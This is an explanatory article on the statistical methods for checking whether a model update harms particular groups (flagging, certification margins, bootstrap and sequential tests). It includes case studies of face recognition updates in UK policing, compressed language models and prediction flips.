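| *Groups flagged* | *5 without correction* | *1* | *2* | *4* |

Benjamini–Hochberg flags the third group, even though its P value misses its cut-off, because the fourth group's P value meets its own. If the update affected none of the 20 groups, about 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 groups would have P values below 0.01 by chance. If four groups have P values that low, roughly 0.2 false alarms should be among them, or 5% of the four.

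Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend Benjamini–Hochberg for flagging groups, arguing that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly declaring it safe. This seems right for model updates. A false flag takes the developers some time and a few hundred more questions to check, while a missed loss falls on people who may never find out about it. Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, the method keeps the expected share of false flags within the chosen limit if the groups don't overlap. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, built Holm's correction into a toolbox for testing medical imaging models.

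Any correction makes real losses harder to flag. In a group measured as imprecisely as the Swahili speakers, a single test flags an observed loss of 4.6 points or more. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the observed loss has to reach 7.9 points. A developer who tracks more groups can therefore miss larger losses in each, and a report that no group was flagged is weak evidence that no group is worse off.

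### Certifying that no group lost too much

To certify an update, testers must reject the null hypothesis that at least one group has lost more than the margin. They test each group separately at the 5% level and certify the update only if every group passes.

If the update is certified only when every group passes its own test, the testers don't need to correct for the number of groups. If the update makes one group, say Swahili speakers, worse off by more than the margin, the testers can wrongly certify it only if that group passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The other groups must pass too, which can only lower the chance. The tests don't have to be independent, so the groups can overlap.

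Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger developed it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980 report, 1982 journal article) for buyers checking whether a product meets several standards at once. Upholstery fabric, for example, had to meet standards for strength, shrinkage, colorfastness and flammability. No one had a realistic statistical model of how these properties vary together, but a buyer could test each one at the 5% level, accept the fabric only if it passed every test, and still accept bad fabric at most 5% of the time.

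Testers use the similarly named union-intersection test when a single positive result is enough for a finding, as when they ask whether any group is worse off. This test does need a correction. In Berger and Senn (2014), *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, Berger points out that running its individual tests at 5% pushes the overall error rate above 5%.

Each test should stay at the 5% level even though all the groups have to pass. Berger shows that the chance of wrongly passing an update can come as close as you like to the full 5% when one group just fails its standard and the others are far above theirs. A harmful update can easily look like this, with large gains in English and Spanish and a moderate loss in Swahili. The chance is much smaller when every group is harmed. If four groups have all lost slightly more than the margin, independent tests will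 pass them all with a probability of 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000. In its final guidance of 2022, the FDA also rejects easier tests for drugs that must succeed on every one of several measures. It asks for no correction in these cases, but it doesn't accept testing each measure at 6% or 7% to make up for the difficulty of passing them all.

*Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs a more powerful test than the simple one for estimates that follow a bell curve. But under fairly general conditions, the simple test is the most powerful one in which better results can never turn a pass into a fail. Any more powerful test must therefore sometimes fail an update that did better in every group than one it would have passed. Such a rule would be hard to defend to developers or users.

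Certifying each group separately differs from certifying the whole update because each certificate is another chance of error. If a developer publishes a list of languages that the update did not harm, any wrong entry misleads the people who speak that language. Cherian and Candès therefore limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. With a Bonferroni correction for four languages, each test uses a 1.25% significance level to keep that chance at or below 5%.

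### Why the margin cannot be zero

No practical test can reliably show that a group lost nothing at all if the update left that group unaffected. A test at the 5% level with a margin of zero has its cut-off set so that a group whose true change is exactly zero passes only 5% of the time. Adding questions doesn't help, because the standard error shrinks but the observed change must still be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. With four unaffected groups, the update would pass about once in 160,000 attempts. Only an update that improved every group could reliably pass.

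A margin gives an unaffected group room to pass. With a margin of 2 points, the testers compute a lower bound for each group,

lower bound = change − 1.645 × standard error

and the group passes if this is above −2. The price is that an update can pass even if every group has really lost 1.9 points, and such losses can add up over successive updates.

How much loss is tolerable depends on how a wrong answer affects someone, which can't be determined by statistics. For the health assistant, clinicians who know the consequences and Swahili speakers who would bear them should help decide. The developers benefit from a wide margin because it makes the test cheaper and easier to pass. They can reasonably set different margins for different kinds of question, such as a narrower one for drug doses. Setting wider margins for smaller groups because they are expensive to test is harder to justify,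 since it allows the largest losses in the groups that affect the average least.

Developers also have to fix the margin before anyone sees the results. Swahili's lower bound is −8.6, so a developer who chose the margin afterward could pick 9 points and certify the update. The FDA similarly requires drug companies to specify their hypotheses and analyses in advance and not change them once they know which patients received which treatment. Sutariya and Petersen warn about the related problem of testers choosing which groups to test after inspecting the results.

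### Both tests on the health assistant

With a 2-point margin and one-sided tests at 5%, the results for the four languages are:

| Language | Change | Lower bound | Within the margin? | P value for a loss | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +4 | +3.4 | Yes | Over 0.99 | No |
| Spanish | +3 | +1.9 | Yes | Over 0.99 | No |
| Hindi | +1 | −0.9 | Yes | 0.80 | No |
| Swahili | −4 | −8.6 | No | 0.08 | No |

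The developers cannot certify the update, because Swahili fails. They cannot flag Swahili either, and correcting for four tests would weaken the case for flagging it further. They could still certify the other three languages separately. Even at the stricter 1.25% level, Hindi's lower bound is −1.6, just inside the margin.

A group can also pass the first test but be flagged by the second. If a large group lost 1 point with a standard error of 0.4, its lower bound would be about −1.7, which is within the margin, but its P value would be below 0.01. The loss would be real but small enough that the testers had agreed beforehand to accept it.

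The developers need more Swahili questions. If the true loss is 4 points, they need about 600 questions for an 80% chance of flagging it with a single test at the 5% level, or about 940 with a Bonferroni correction for four languages. If the update did Swahili no harm, certifying the language takes many more.

### What certification costs

An unaffected group's measured change varies around zero, and 80% of the time it is no lower than 0.842 standard errors below zero. To pass, it must be at least 1.645 standard errors above the bottom of the margin. For an 80% chance of passing, the margin therefore has to cover 0.842 + 1.645 standard errors. If v is the share of changed answers and m the margin as a proportion, an unaffected group's standard error is √(v/n), which gives

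n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v / m²

In Swahili, 16% of the answers changed. With that share and a 2-point margin, the test needs about 2,500 questions. The developers have 200, which would give an unaffected group only about a 17% chance of passing.

Having to pass in every group raises the required sample size further. The FDA gives the example of a drug that must succeed on two independent measures, with 80% power on each. Its chance of succeeding on both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With four independent groups and 80% power in each, the chance of passing in all four is 41%. Raising that chance to 80% requires 94.6% power in each group, which means replacing 0.842 in the formula with 1.605 and increases n to about 4,200 per group.

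| Margin | One group | Each of 4 groups | Each of 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,900 | 16,900 | 24,700 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 4,200 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 400 | 680 | 990 |

The number of questions needed per group rises slowly with the number of groups, but the total rises fast. With a 2-point margin, four groups need about 17,000 questions in total, and 20 groups need about 124,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, both per group and in total.

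Developers can reduce the number of questions they need by averaging several answers to each one, because much of the variation in Swahili came from random differences between runs. Averaging ten answers per question from each model would cut the requirement from about 2,500 questions to 800 for one group, and from 4,200 to 1,400 for each of four groups. A group that improved also needs fewer questions than one the update didn't affect. If an update raised true Swahili accuracy by 2 points, the distance to the bottom of the margin would double, and about 600 questions would be enough to test that group alone, even with one answer per question.

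These drawbacks explain the appeal of flagging, which requires no minimum amount of data and so rewards developers for testing small groups on few questions. Certification reverses this incentive, because a developer can help an unaffected group pass only by collecting more data or openly defending a wider margin.

### Do the effects differ in direction?

Clinical researchers have long faced a related problem: a drug may help some patients and harm others. They call this a qualitative interaction, to distinguish it from a drug that helps everyone to different degrees. In 1985 the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for it, which works equally well for model updates. The null hypothesis is that the true effects all point the same way, so that either no group lost or no group gained. Testers then

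1. divide each group's change by its standard error and square the result,
2. add up the squares for the groups that gained, and separately for those that lost,
3. compare the smaller sum with a critical value, which at the 5% level is 2.71 for two groups and 5.43 for four.

If all the effects point the same way, any changes in the other direction are due to chance, and the smaller sum should be low. For the health assistant, the squares for the three gains add up to about 135, nearly all of it from English and Spanish. Swahili has the only loss, so the smaller sum is (4/2.81)², or 2.0. This is far below the significance threshold of 5.43, and P is 0.27. With the same standard error, the Swahili loss would have had to be about 6.6 points to reach significance.

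The P value is higher than the 0.08 from the test of Swahili alone because the critical value allows for any of the groups showing a loss by chance, so the correction for many groups is built in. A significant result would indicate that some groups gained and others lost, which the average hides. But the test cannot replace the other two. It does not identify the group that lost, it would not detect an update that harmed every group, and a nonsignificant result like this one does not show that no group lost.

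### A bootstrap for overlapping groups

Bonferroni's correction is wasteful when groups overlap. Women over 50 are also women, so if luck makes the update look bad for one group, it will often look bad for the other, and the two tests carry less risk than two independent ones. Cherian and Candès take account of this with the bootstrap, a method that estimates how much results vary by resampling the data. To get lower bounds for all groups at once, testers

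1. draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all,
2. compute how far each group's result in the new sample exceeds its original result, scaled to take account of the group's size,
3. keep only the largest of these excesses,
4. repeat this hundreds of times and find the value that 95% of the largest excesses stay below,
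5. scale this value back for each group and subtract it from the group's original result.

The correction comes from the largest error across all the groups, so the bounds hold for every group at once, with 95% confidence in large samples. Testers can pick the most worrying group after seeing all the results and still rely on its bound, as long as that group was in the original collection.

Without the scaling in the second step, a group with a handful of cases would produce errors so large that the bounds for every group would become useless. Cherian and Candès choose the scaling so that groups above a certain size, 1% of the data in their experiments, get bounds of roughly the usual width, while smaller groups get much wider ones.

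To apply the method to an update, developers can use the same +1, −1 and 0 scores as in a paired comparison, and check whether each group's lower bound is above the bottom of the margin. The bounds can be less reliable with small test sets. In simulations, the scaled version's bounds were meant to all hold at once in 90% of trials. They did so in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 cases, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

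Cherian and Candès also tried their methods on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above the average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. These included nearly every group of defendants under 25, so a problem that earlier work had described in terms of race also concerned age. They then used a measure that the program's makers preferred, the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend, and could certify that the label was at least as informative for Black defendants as for white ones. Developers can reach opposite verdicts about the same group by using different measures, which is another reason to choose the measure before the test.

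### Stopping early and choosing cases along the way

All these methods assume that testers decide in advance how many questions to ask, but in practice they often watch the results come in and stop when the answer looks clear. With an ordinary test, someone who recalculates the P value after every new result and stops when it drops below 0.05 is certain to find a "significant" difference eventually, even if there is none.

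A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the test, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. Testers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they want. Denoodt, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences*, developed narrower sequences for tracking several measures at once. In a simulated comparison of two websites on ten measures, the new sequences detected a difference after 178 batches of data, while the older methods needed more than 5,000 or reached no decision.

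They also compared an existing classifier with a proposed replacement, using census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They tracked six measures, including overall accuracy and the accuracy for four groups. After 356 batches, they could certify that the new classifier was more accurate overall. After all 509 batches, the interval for this gain ran from 0.6 to 3.7 points, but the data were still compatible with a loss of up to 4 points for women. A company that stopped once the overall gain was certified would have released the new classifier without knowing whether it was less accurate for women. If the company had first required evidence that no group lost more than 2 points, it would have had to keep testing.

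*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives testers even more freedom. The auditor may choose each new case based on earlier results, for example by concentrating on a group that seems to be doing badly. The method treats a test as a series of bets. It was originally designed to compare a model's scores with a fixed threshold, but it can be adapted to test updates. Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets on every changed answer that the new model got it wrong. A newly wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.4, and a newly right one multiplies it by 0.6. If the update harmed no group, newly wrong answers are at most as likely as newly right ones whichever group the tester picks, so no strategy makes money on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a tester who gets there can stop and report that the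 update harmed a group, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

The 20 newly wrong and 12 newly right Swahili answers would turn $1 into $1.82, far short of $20. If answers to further questions kept changing in the same proportion, the tester would reach $20 after about 1,000 questions.

Zhou and colleagues use two opposing null hypotheses. The first is that no group above a minimum size scores below the threshold, and the second is that the auditor's strategy will find such a group. Rejecting the first shows that the model fails for some group, while rejecting the second shows only that the model passed this audit. They prove that, with a large enough budget, passing is also evidence that no such group exists, provided the auditor's strategy is certain to converge on a failing group whenever there is one.

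Weak auditors often fall short of this. In experiments with science questions, the researchers made a simulated model worse at chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the problem was could prove it existed with 15 to 25 cases, but auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty model. A real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes was 88% accurate overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories without being told which they were.

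A search that follows up early signs of trouble can use few cases to find a group that an update leaves worse off, so it suits groups whose answers are expensive to grade. But developers who report that their auditors found no such group should also report how good those auditors are at finding one, which they could measure by, for example, testing them on a model known to be worse for some group.

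A test can also check only whether a badly served group exists, without identifying it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) designed such a test for programs that predict medical risks, in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*. They use part of the data to learn where a program's predictions are likely to be off by more than an agreed tolerance. They then sort the remaining cases by expected error and check whether the actual errors are larger among the cases with the largest expected errors. On a program that predicts deaths, this test had more than twice the power of existing methods. A positive result would give developers a reason to run a larger test that can identify the group.

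### When a worst-group gain is a product of selection

Developers often have several candidate updates and may try to protect small groups by choosing the one with the best score for its worst-served group. That winning score is likely to be too high. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this effect for prompts, the written instructions that developers give a model. They compared an original prompt with up to 36 alternatives on three tasks and measured accuracy for the worst-served group, averaged over the two possible answers.

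In a test of recognizing toxic comments about eight social groups, the best of 36 alternative prompts raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 points. To find out how much of this was luck, Marchenko and Somov resampled the test cases thousands of times, subtracted each prompt's measured gain so that only noise remained, and recorded the best result each time. If none of the prompts had been better than the original, the best of the 36 would still have shown an average gain of 2.7 points by chance, more than the 1.9 points reported.

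The worst group's score is noisier than the score on the whole test because each group contains only part of the data and because luck partly determines which group scores lowest. On all three tasks, chance alone gave the best prompt a gain about three times as large on the worst group's score as on the whole test's.

The same measure can also hide a real gain. In a test in six languages, the original prompt served Amharic speakers worst. One alternative raised accuracy in Amharic by 6.1 points, a significant gain. But German fell slightly and became the new worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend also reporting the change for the group that was worst off at the start. For an update, reporting the change for every group includes this figure.

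Dividing the same data into more groups also makes real gains harder to detect. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence contradicts another, 17 of 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the original prompt on the full test. Splitting the same examples into ten random groups and looking at the worst one reduced the typical number of significant gains to zero, although the average effect size did not change.

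Four prompts, all optimized for Gemma 3 12B, significantly improved results for the group that was worst off at the start. When the researchers used the same prompts with two other models, none of the gains held up, and two of the prompts made that group significantly worse off. A prompt tuned to help Swahili speakers under one model may harm them under its replacement, so developers who change the model but keep the prompt need to test the two together.

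Choosing among several updates also undermines the guarantee that lets developers certify an update without a correction. Suppose they have ten candidates, each of which harms Swahili speakers by slightly more than the margin and has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If they test all ten and release whichever one passes, the chance of releasing a harmful update can reach about 40% when the tests are independent. To keep that chance to at most 5%, they can divide the 5% among the ten candidates, or choose one candidate first and then certify it on questions not used to choose it.

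## What updates have done to different groups

Few organizations publish each group's results both before and after an update. The best-known early comparison came after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of programs that classify faces as male or female.

### Face analysis after a public audit

The three companies named in *Gender Shades*, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, all released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the new versions on the same set of parliamentary portraits, and they published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*. The table gives error rates before and after the updates.

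| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% → 1.5% | 6.0% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% → 17.0% | 12.0% → 0.6% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.7% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 0.5% |

Errors also fell for lighter-skinned women in all three products, so on this test the Microsoft and IBM updates left none of the four groups worse off. Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned men rose from 0.7% to 1.3%, but that is only two more mistakes in about 320 portraits, which could easily be chance.

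The group that the first audit had shown to be worst served gained the most. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found that they misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Public criticism may explain the difference between these products and those of the three companies criticized after the first audit, but nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos products earlier, so they may have been improving too. The three criticized companies also knew which test they had failed, and may have improved more on its portraits than on other faces.

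Differences between groups remain common in face recognition, the related task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. Singal reports that they persist in the latest US government tests (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

### The UK police face search

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 such searches a month. The program, made by Cognitec, gives each pair of faces a similarity score. If police set a threshold, the program returns only the faces that score above it. A trained operator and an investigating officer must check any match before acting on it.

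The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the version in use. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The testers searched for pictures of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. The database also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914, where any face above the threshold was a false match.

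| Threshold | Correct matches | False matches, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Asian people produced false matches 100 times as often as searches for white people. The false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Almost all of that difference came from Black women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. A threshold of 0.90 removed every false match, but the program then found only 83% of the Black men in the database, compared with 99% of the Asian men.

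A false match harms someone in the database, not the unknown person in the picture, because the person matched may be suspected of a crime somebody else committed. The faces returned usually share the sex and ethnicity of the person searched for, so Black women in the database are most at risk when the search is for another Black woman.

The Home Office's summary does not give the threshold that police use, but it says that at that threshold the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In NPL's test, the program achieved this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least one in ten searches for a Black woman produced a false match. The summary describes the problem as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

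An earlier update to this system, in 2021, also had mixed results. It returned seven times as many correct matches, but with more false positives for women than for men, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. This gap between groups after the update doesn't show whether women were worse off than before it. Wilding and Boffey also found that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

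### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested it on the same volunteers' pictures and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Idemia's similarity scores use a different scale. Two pictures of the same person always scored at least 3,981, and pictures of two different people never scored above 3,051. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the algorithm therefore found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group.

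Within that range, no group could have done better under Cognitec, so replacing it left no group worse off on these pictures. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

The Home Office claimed in its summary that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Hanson (2026) similarly promised settings with "no statistically significant bias" in *Biometrics*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. These claims are weaker than the claim that no group is worse off, because they compare groups under the new algorithm and ignore how each group fared under the old one.

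In NPL's figures, a threshold of 2,212 meets the Home Office's standard but would leave some groups worse off. NPL found no significant differences in false matches between groups at that threshold. The table compares this setting with Cognitec at 0.80, though NPL did not make this comparison.

| False matches | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | −6.1 |
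| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | −2.5 |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | −0.9 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | +0.4 |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | +1.0 |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | +1.9 |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | −0.7 |

The overall rate falls and the gaps between groups narrow, but three of the six groups get more false matches. The increase for Black men is small enough to be due to chance. White people get roughly 25 false matches in about 1,600 searches, compared with about one under Cognitec, although a few volunteers may account for most of them.

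The overall improvement also depends on the test's equal mix of groups. NPL gives the number of arrests in each group, and most of the people arrested are white men. If police searches had the same mix as arrests, the false match rate would be about 0.6% for Cognitec at 0.80 and 1.8% for Idemia at 2,212. With that mix, the update would triple false matches, even though it reduced them by a quarter in the laboratory test.

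Police could avoid this by choosing a threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, but that range comes from clear pictures taken by cooperative volunteers. NPL warns that scores change with picture quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold for their own pictures, which often come from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has about a hundred times as many chances of a false match.

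The sample was also small, with 60 Black women. If 5% of all Black women had a face that would produce a false match, there would still be a nearly 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) that none of the 60 did. The finding of "no significant variation" is even weaker evidence, because NPL could not show a real difference between the rates of 3.8% for Black women and 0.8% for Black men at 2,212.

In a letter of March 19, 2026, titled *Facial Recognition Technology*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm and when the new one would be fully in use. It also asked whether police had to use the unbiased settings or could choose others, and how many people had been arrested after a wrong identification.

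Six days later, the policing minister said in a written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds and that a chief constable sets one threshold for all forces. The minister added that the police inspectorate would examine whether the searches had led to wrongful arrests.

On November 4, 2026, the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start rolling out the new algorithm "from next year". The announcement calls the algorithm "highly accurate and without bias" and no longer mentions settings. The government also plans to require independent tests of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. An update like the one in the table could pass these tests unless the new rules also require a comparison with the system being replaced.

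Keeping an old model can also harm people. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec says its later versions greatly reduced the bias. If so, Black women faced more bias because the police had not updated the program.

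### Compressed language models

Companies often replace a language model with a compressed version, which needs less memory and is cheaper to run. They can compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization) or removing some of its parts (pruning). Average scores often change little, so users may never learn of the switch.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models of eight or nine billion parameters. On PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by how well known their subjects are, they measured how much of its accuracy each model kept:

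retention = compressed model's accuracy / original model's accuracy

In nearly every combination of model and compression method, retention was lower for well-known facts than for obscure ones, although one might expect a compressed model to forget obscure facts first. The differences were small under mild quantization and largest under a kind of pruning that removes a fixed number of weights from every small group. Under that method, retention for obscure facts was 23 to 40 points above the model's overall retention.

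The original models answered questions about well-known subjects correctly far more often than questions about obscure ones, and the compressed models usually still did. But a group that starts with higher accuracy and keeps a smaller share of it also loses more percentage points. If accuracy fell from 50% to 40% on well-known facts and from 20% to 18% on obscure ones, the first group would keep 80% of its accuracy and lose 10 points, while the second would keep 90% and lose 2. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions, called Head-to-Tail.

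Even mild compression, which seemed to do little damage by the usual measures, made 22% to 35% of the previously correct answers on PopQA wrong. The compressed models were still fairly confident in many of these wrong answers, with median confidence typically between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale adjusted to match how often they were right, so a user would have had little warning.

These groups are made up of facts, not people. To look for effects on people, Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links men and women to stereotypical occupations. Under one quantization method, stereotyped choices rose by about 6 points in the male examples and fell by about 4 in the female ones, while the overall change was close to zero. Under one pruning method, the changes were +7 and −9 points, respectively.

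Such opposite shifts would not show up in an average, but some of them may be due to chance. For a different pruning method, the 95% interval for the overall change ran from −9.1 to +4.2 points. If the other methods' results are equally uncertain, an interval for half of the examples would extend about nine points either way, and most of these shifts are no larger than that.

The most extreme results are weaker evidence than they look. In one compressed model, stereotyped choices fell by 53 points for the word "secretary". In another, they rose by 37.5 points for people with Down's syndrome, but the interval ran from −17 to +74. Both figures were picked out as the largest among many, which tends to exaggerate them. The study gives good evidence that compression turns many right answers into wrong ones, and weaker evidence that it harms any particular group of people.

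### Personalized toxicity settings

Developers can also change how a model behaves without altering the model itself, for example by rewriting users' prompts before they reach it, and users experience this as an update. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) tested seven such methods for adapting a model to how much each user minds offensive language.

The researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds rated chatbot answers. An automatic classifier scored each answer for six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. The researchers inferred what each person minded from the scores of the answers that person disliked. They then applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B on 200 prompts, three times each. They measured how far the toxicity scores of the model's answers were from those of the answer the user had liked best. A smaller distance meant better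 alignment with the user.

All seven methods reduced the average distance, by 28% to 47%. The method that rewrote prompts reduced it by 28% on average but increased it for mixed-race users, leaving them worse off than with the unmodified model.

One of the researchers' examples suggests how rewriting a prompt can do harm. A user wrote "Males being falsely accused of sexual harassment", which the method changed to "Unjust accusations against men regarding sexual misconduct". After this seemingly harmless change, the model's answer was 67% further from the one the user preferred. Another method kept the original prompt and added instructions and examples about insults, and the model's answer was 65% closer.

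The result for mixed-race users is only a reason to test further. Testing seven methods across several racial and age groups gave dozens of chances for an unlucky result, and the 200 prompts left few for the smaller groups. The researchers urge caution because the groups differ in size and nobody asked the users directly what they found offensive. The classifier may also misread some dialects or identity terms and so misjudge what certain groups dislike.

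### Right answers that become wrong

A group's average score can rise even though many of its members lose answers they relied on. Researchers call an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test questions that flip this way. The health assistant's update produced 330 negative flips in 10,000 answers.

| Language | Per-group change | Newly wrong | Share of all questions | Share of old right answers |
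|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +4 | 210 | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Spanish | +3 | 60 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Hindi | +1 | 40 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Swahili | −4 | 20 | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| All | +3.4 | 330 | 3.3% | 4.3% |

Hindi speakers gained a point overall, but one in 13 of the right answers they had been getting became wrong. These losses matter to anyone who relies on what the old model got right. If a nurse trusts the assistant's answers about one drug and the update makes them wrong, better answers about another drug won't protect her patients. Software built on a model can also fail when answers it depends on become wrong.

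Some flips would happen without the update, because a model's answers vary from run to run. In the earlier example, this variation would account for about 12 of the 20 flips in Swahili. Testers should therefore subtract the number of flips between two runs of the same model, or count an answer as right only if the model gets it right in most of several runs.

Small changes in the average allow very different numbers of flips. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, a 2021 workshop paper, prove that

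negative flip rate ≤ the smaller of (old model's accuracy, new model's error rate)

because a flip requires the old model to be right and the new one to be wrong. For Swahili these figures are 60% and 44%, so anything up to 44% of the answers could have flipped. The limit for English is only 16%. A more accurate new model therefore leaves less room for flips, though it doesn't prevent them.

Bertran and colleagues also explain why flips occur even when a developer merely trains the same kind of model again. Training involves chance, so two models with equal accuracy make somewhat different mistakes. Suppose that each newly trained model has probability p of getting a certain question right. For two models trained independently,

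chance of a negative flip = p × (1 − p)

This is 25% when p is 0.5 and 9% when p is 0.9. Combining several models into an ensemble makes the answers depend less on randomness in training, so p moves toward 0 or 1 and flips become rarer.

### Limiting flips in every group

When new training data is unevenly distributed across groups, an update may help the groups with the most new data and harm the rest. To simulate this, Bertran and colleagues trained image classifiers on 40% of a dataset, then added all the remaining images from one group and trained again. They repeated this for each group in three datasets. In CelebA, the classifier labeled people as blond or not blond, and the groups were combinations of hair color and gender. In Waterbirds, it distinguished waterbirds from land birds against different backgrounds. In CIFAR-10, each of the ten kinds of object was a group.

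They compared several ways of training the second model. Ordinary training minimizes the average error. Worst-group training gives more weight to whichever group has the highest error. Their group-referenced method compares each group's error with its error under the old model and gives more weight to the groups that have improved least. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the group that fared worst, averaged over which group received new data.

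| Dataset | How they trained the first model | Ordinary update | Worst-group update | Group-referenced update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | −4.7 | −7.9 | −1.5 |
| CelebA | Worst-group | −48.3 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | −3.7 | −5.8 | −3.6 |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group | −15.1 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | −7.7 | −6.5 | −5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-group | −11.1 | −6.1 | −5.8 |

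The group-referenced method has the smallest loss in five of the six rows. It also reduced flips in the group with the most flips. When the first model had ordinary training, the highest flip rate for any group was 4.7% on CelebA and 9.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.8% and 13.5% after an ordinary update. But at least one group lost accuracy in every update in the table, whichever method was used.

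The 48-point loss shows that an update can undo earlier gains for a small group. On CelebA, worst-group training had given the first model at least 90% accuracy in every group, while ordinary training left one group at 37%. When the researchers updated the fairer model in the ordinary way, most of that advantage disappeared. A developer who has improved accuracy for a small group therefore has to protect that improvement at each update.

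Worst-group training can itself leave a group worse off. On CelebA, applying it to an ordinary first model raised accuracy by 53 points for the group that gained most but lowered it by 7.9 points for another group.

Bertran and colleagues also tested a method that compared the old and new models' errors on each training image instead of each group. It mostly did no better than ordinary training, because preserving correct answers on the training images did not reliably preserve them on new ones. All of these experiments used small image classifiers and extremely imbalanced new data, so the losses may not be the same size for chatbots.

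### Updates to commercial model services

*Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studied real updates to six services that companies sell to software developers. Three were image-tagging services from Microsoft, Google and EveryPixel, which list the objects in a picture. The other three were language models from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. The researchers used public databases that had stored the services' answers from before and after each update.

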